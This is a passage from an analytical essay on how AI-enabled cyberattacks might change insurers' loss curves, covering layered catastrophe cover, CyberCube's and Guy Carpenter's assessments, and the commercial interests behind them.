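A safeguard can undo the change only if it acts more strongly on large attacks than on small ones. Suppose α fell because attacks spread faster, as in the earlier example of an attack whose harm keeps doubling until defenders stop it. If defenders then stopped attacks at a rate one third higher, α would return to 1.5 and the whole curve to baseline.

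Another option is to contain every attack before its damage exceeds a set limit. With α at 1.125, a $1 billion limit would save an average of $34 million a year, which is less than the $45 million saved by halving attempts, but it would prevent any attack from costing more than $1 billion. A regulator who looked only at expected harm would halve attempts, while one who feared a $10 billion attack would choose containment.

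The best use of refusals also depends on the mechanism. The Frontier Model Forum recommends finding the steps that hold attackers back and concentrating safeguards there. That is good advice for reducing p, but the steps that hold back most attackers may not be the ones that prevent the worst attacks. For example, a fraudster may struggle to write a convincing message, while someone building a worm may struggle to find a software flaw.

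### Routine losses and catastrophe losses

Insurers separate routine losses, which they call attritional, from catastrophes that hit many clients at once. They can learn about routine losses from last year's claims, but they depend on models for catastrophes.

Insurance contracts often divide a loss into layers by size. An insurer might keep the first $10 million of each loss, for example, and a reinsurer might pay the part between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected yearly cost of a layer from a to b is the area under the risk curve between those two amounts:

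∫ λ(x) dx, from a to b

For the exponent of 1.125, the upper layer costs 80 × (1,000^(−0.125) − 10,000^(−0.125)), or $8.4 million a year. The table gives the results for all the changes, with the ratio to baseline in brackets:

| Change | Layer from $1m to $10m | Layer from $1bn to $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.7m | $0.43m |
| Attempts or success × 3 | $41.0m (3) | $1.3m (3) |
| Harm × 3 | $47.1m (3.4) | $2.2m (5.2) |
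| Exponent 1.125 | $20.0m (1.5) | $8.4m (19.5) |
| New class | $13.7m (1.0) | $54m (126) |

An insurer who assumed that both layers had grown equally would be right only if attempts or success had tripled. With the lower exponent, the insurer would see routine costs rise by half and estimate the upper layer at $0.63 million a year, when it actually costs 13 times as much. With the new class, routine claims would not change, but the reinsurer's expected cost would already be 126 times as high.

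Falling or steady claims therefore offer little reassurance to anyone who sells catastrophe cover. Some types of claim became rarer or cheaper in the 2025 figures from Chubb and Coalition, but those figures mostly reflect losses in the lower layers of cover.

### How insurers and modellers responded

CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, responded to Claude Mythos in 2026 by reviewing how much losses could change within a 12-month policy. It published odds from its existing models but no revised assumptions. In those models, CyberCube estimates a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rises at least 10 points above plan, a 10% chance of at least 20 points, and a low single-digit percentage chance of at least 30 points.

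If the planned loss ratio was 60%, a 30-point rise means that claims cost one and a half times as much as expected. Tripled claims would raise the ratio by 120 points. CyberCube recalls that loss ratios across the US industry rose by 30 points on average in 2019, when ransomware spread quickly, and that insurers realized this only when the year's accounts came out in early 2020. One such year doesn't prove that the odds are too low, but it shows that insurers can be late to notice even a large rise in routine losses. The odds combine frequency and severity, so they can't show which of the two CyberCube expects AI to change. Falling premiums also raise the ratio, even if attacks stay the same.

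CyberCube's catastrophe model has a setting for higher attack frequency, which represents periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less inhibited. The company thinks both may now be true. Because the setting is part of a catastrophe model, it can raise the right end of the curve for all cyberattacks, just as more frequent worms do.

Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a 2025 talk by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges reinsurance. The broker's specialists expected AI to increase both the frequency and the severity of cyber events, but not to create a new single point of failure, a shared technology whose breakdown would disrupt many companies. The modelling firms CyberCube and Cyence told them the same. In the example's table, they expected the first few rows but not the last. That judgement may have been reasonable in 2025, but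 it predates Mythos and the agents that solved AISI's simulated networks, and an error about the last row costs the most.

One speaker, Matthew Berninger, said that an attacker who went from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation", the insurers' word for many losses from one cause. A tenfold rise in the middle of a policy year affects all of an insurer's clients together, so signing up more clients doesn't spread that risk. If the attacks are independent, though, the higher yearly count is easier to predict, because random variation falls from about 4% of the count with 520 attacks a year to 1.4% with 5,200.

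The talk also cited Johansmeyer's argument that victims can reverse much of the damage from a cyberattack, which lowers the largest possible loss. This supports treating recovery as protection for the upper layers, provided attackers don't learn to prevent it.

All these firms have a commercial interest in the answer. CyberCube sells the models that insurers would use to study a changing threat, and it ends its post by calling cyber insurance more relevant than ever. Guy Carpenter earns money when insurers buy reinsurance, which they do only when a risk is large enough to worry them but not so large that nobody will cover it. More attacks of a familiar kind fit that description better than a new class of $10 billion attacks does. The firms' judgement may still be right, but a reinsurer should calculate what the upper layer would cost if it is wrong.
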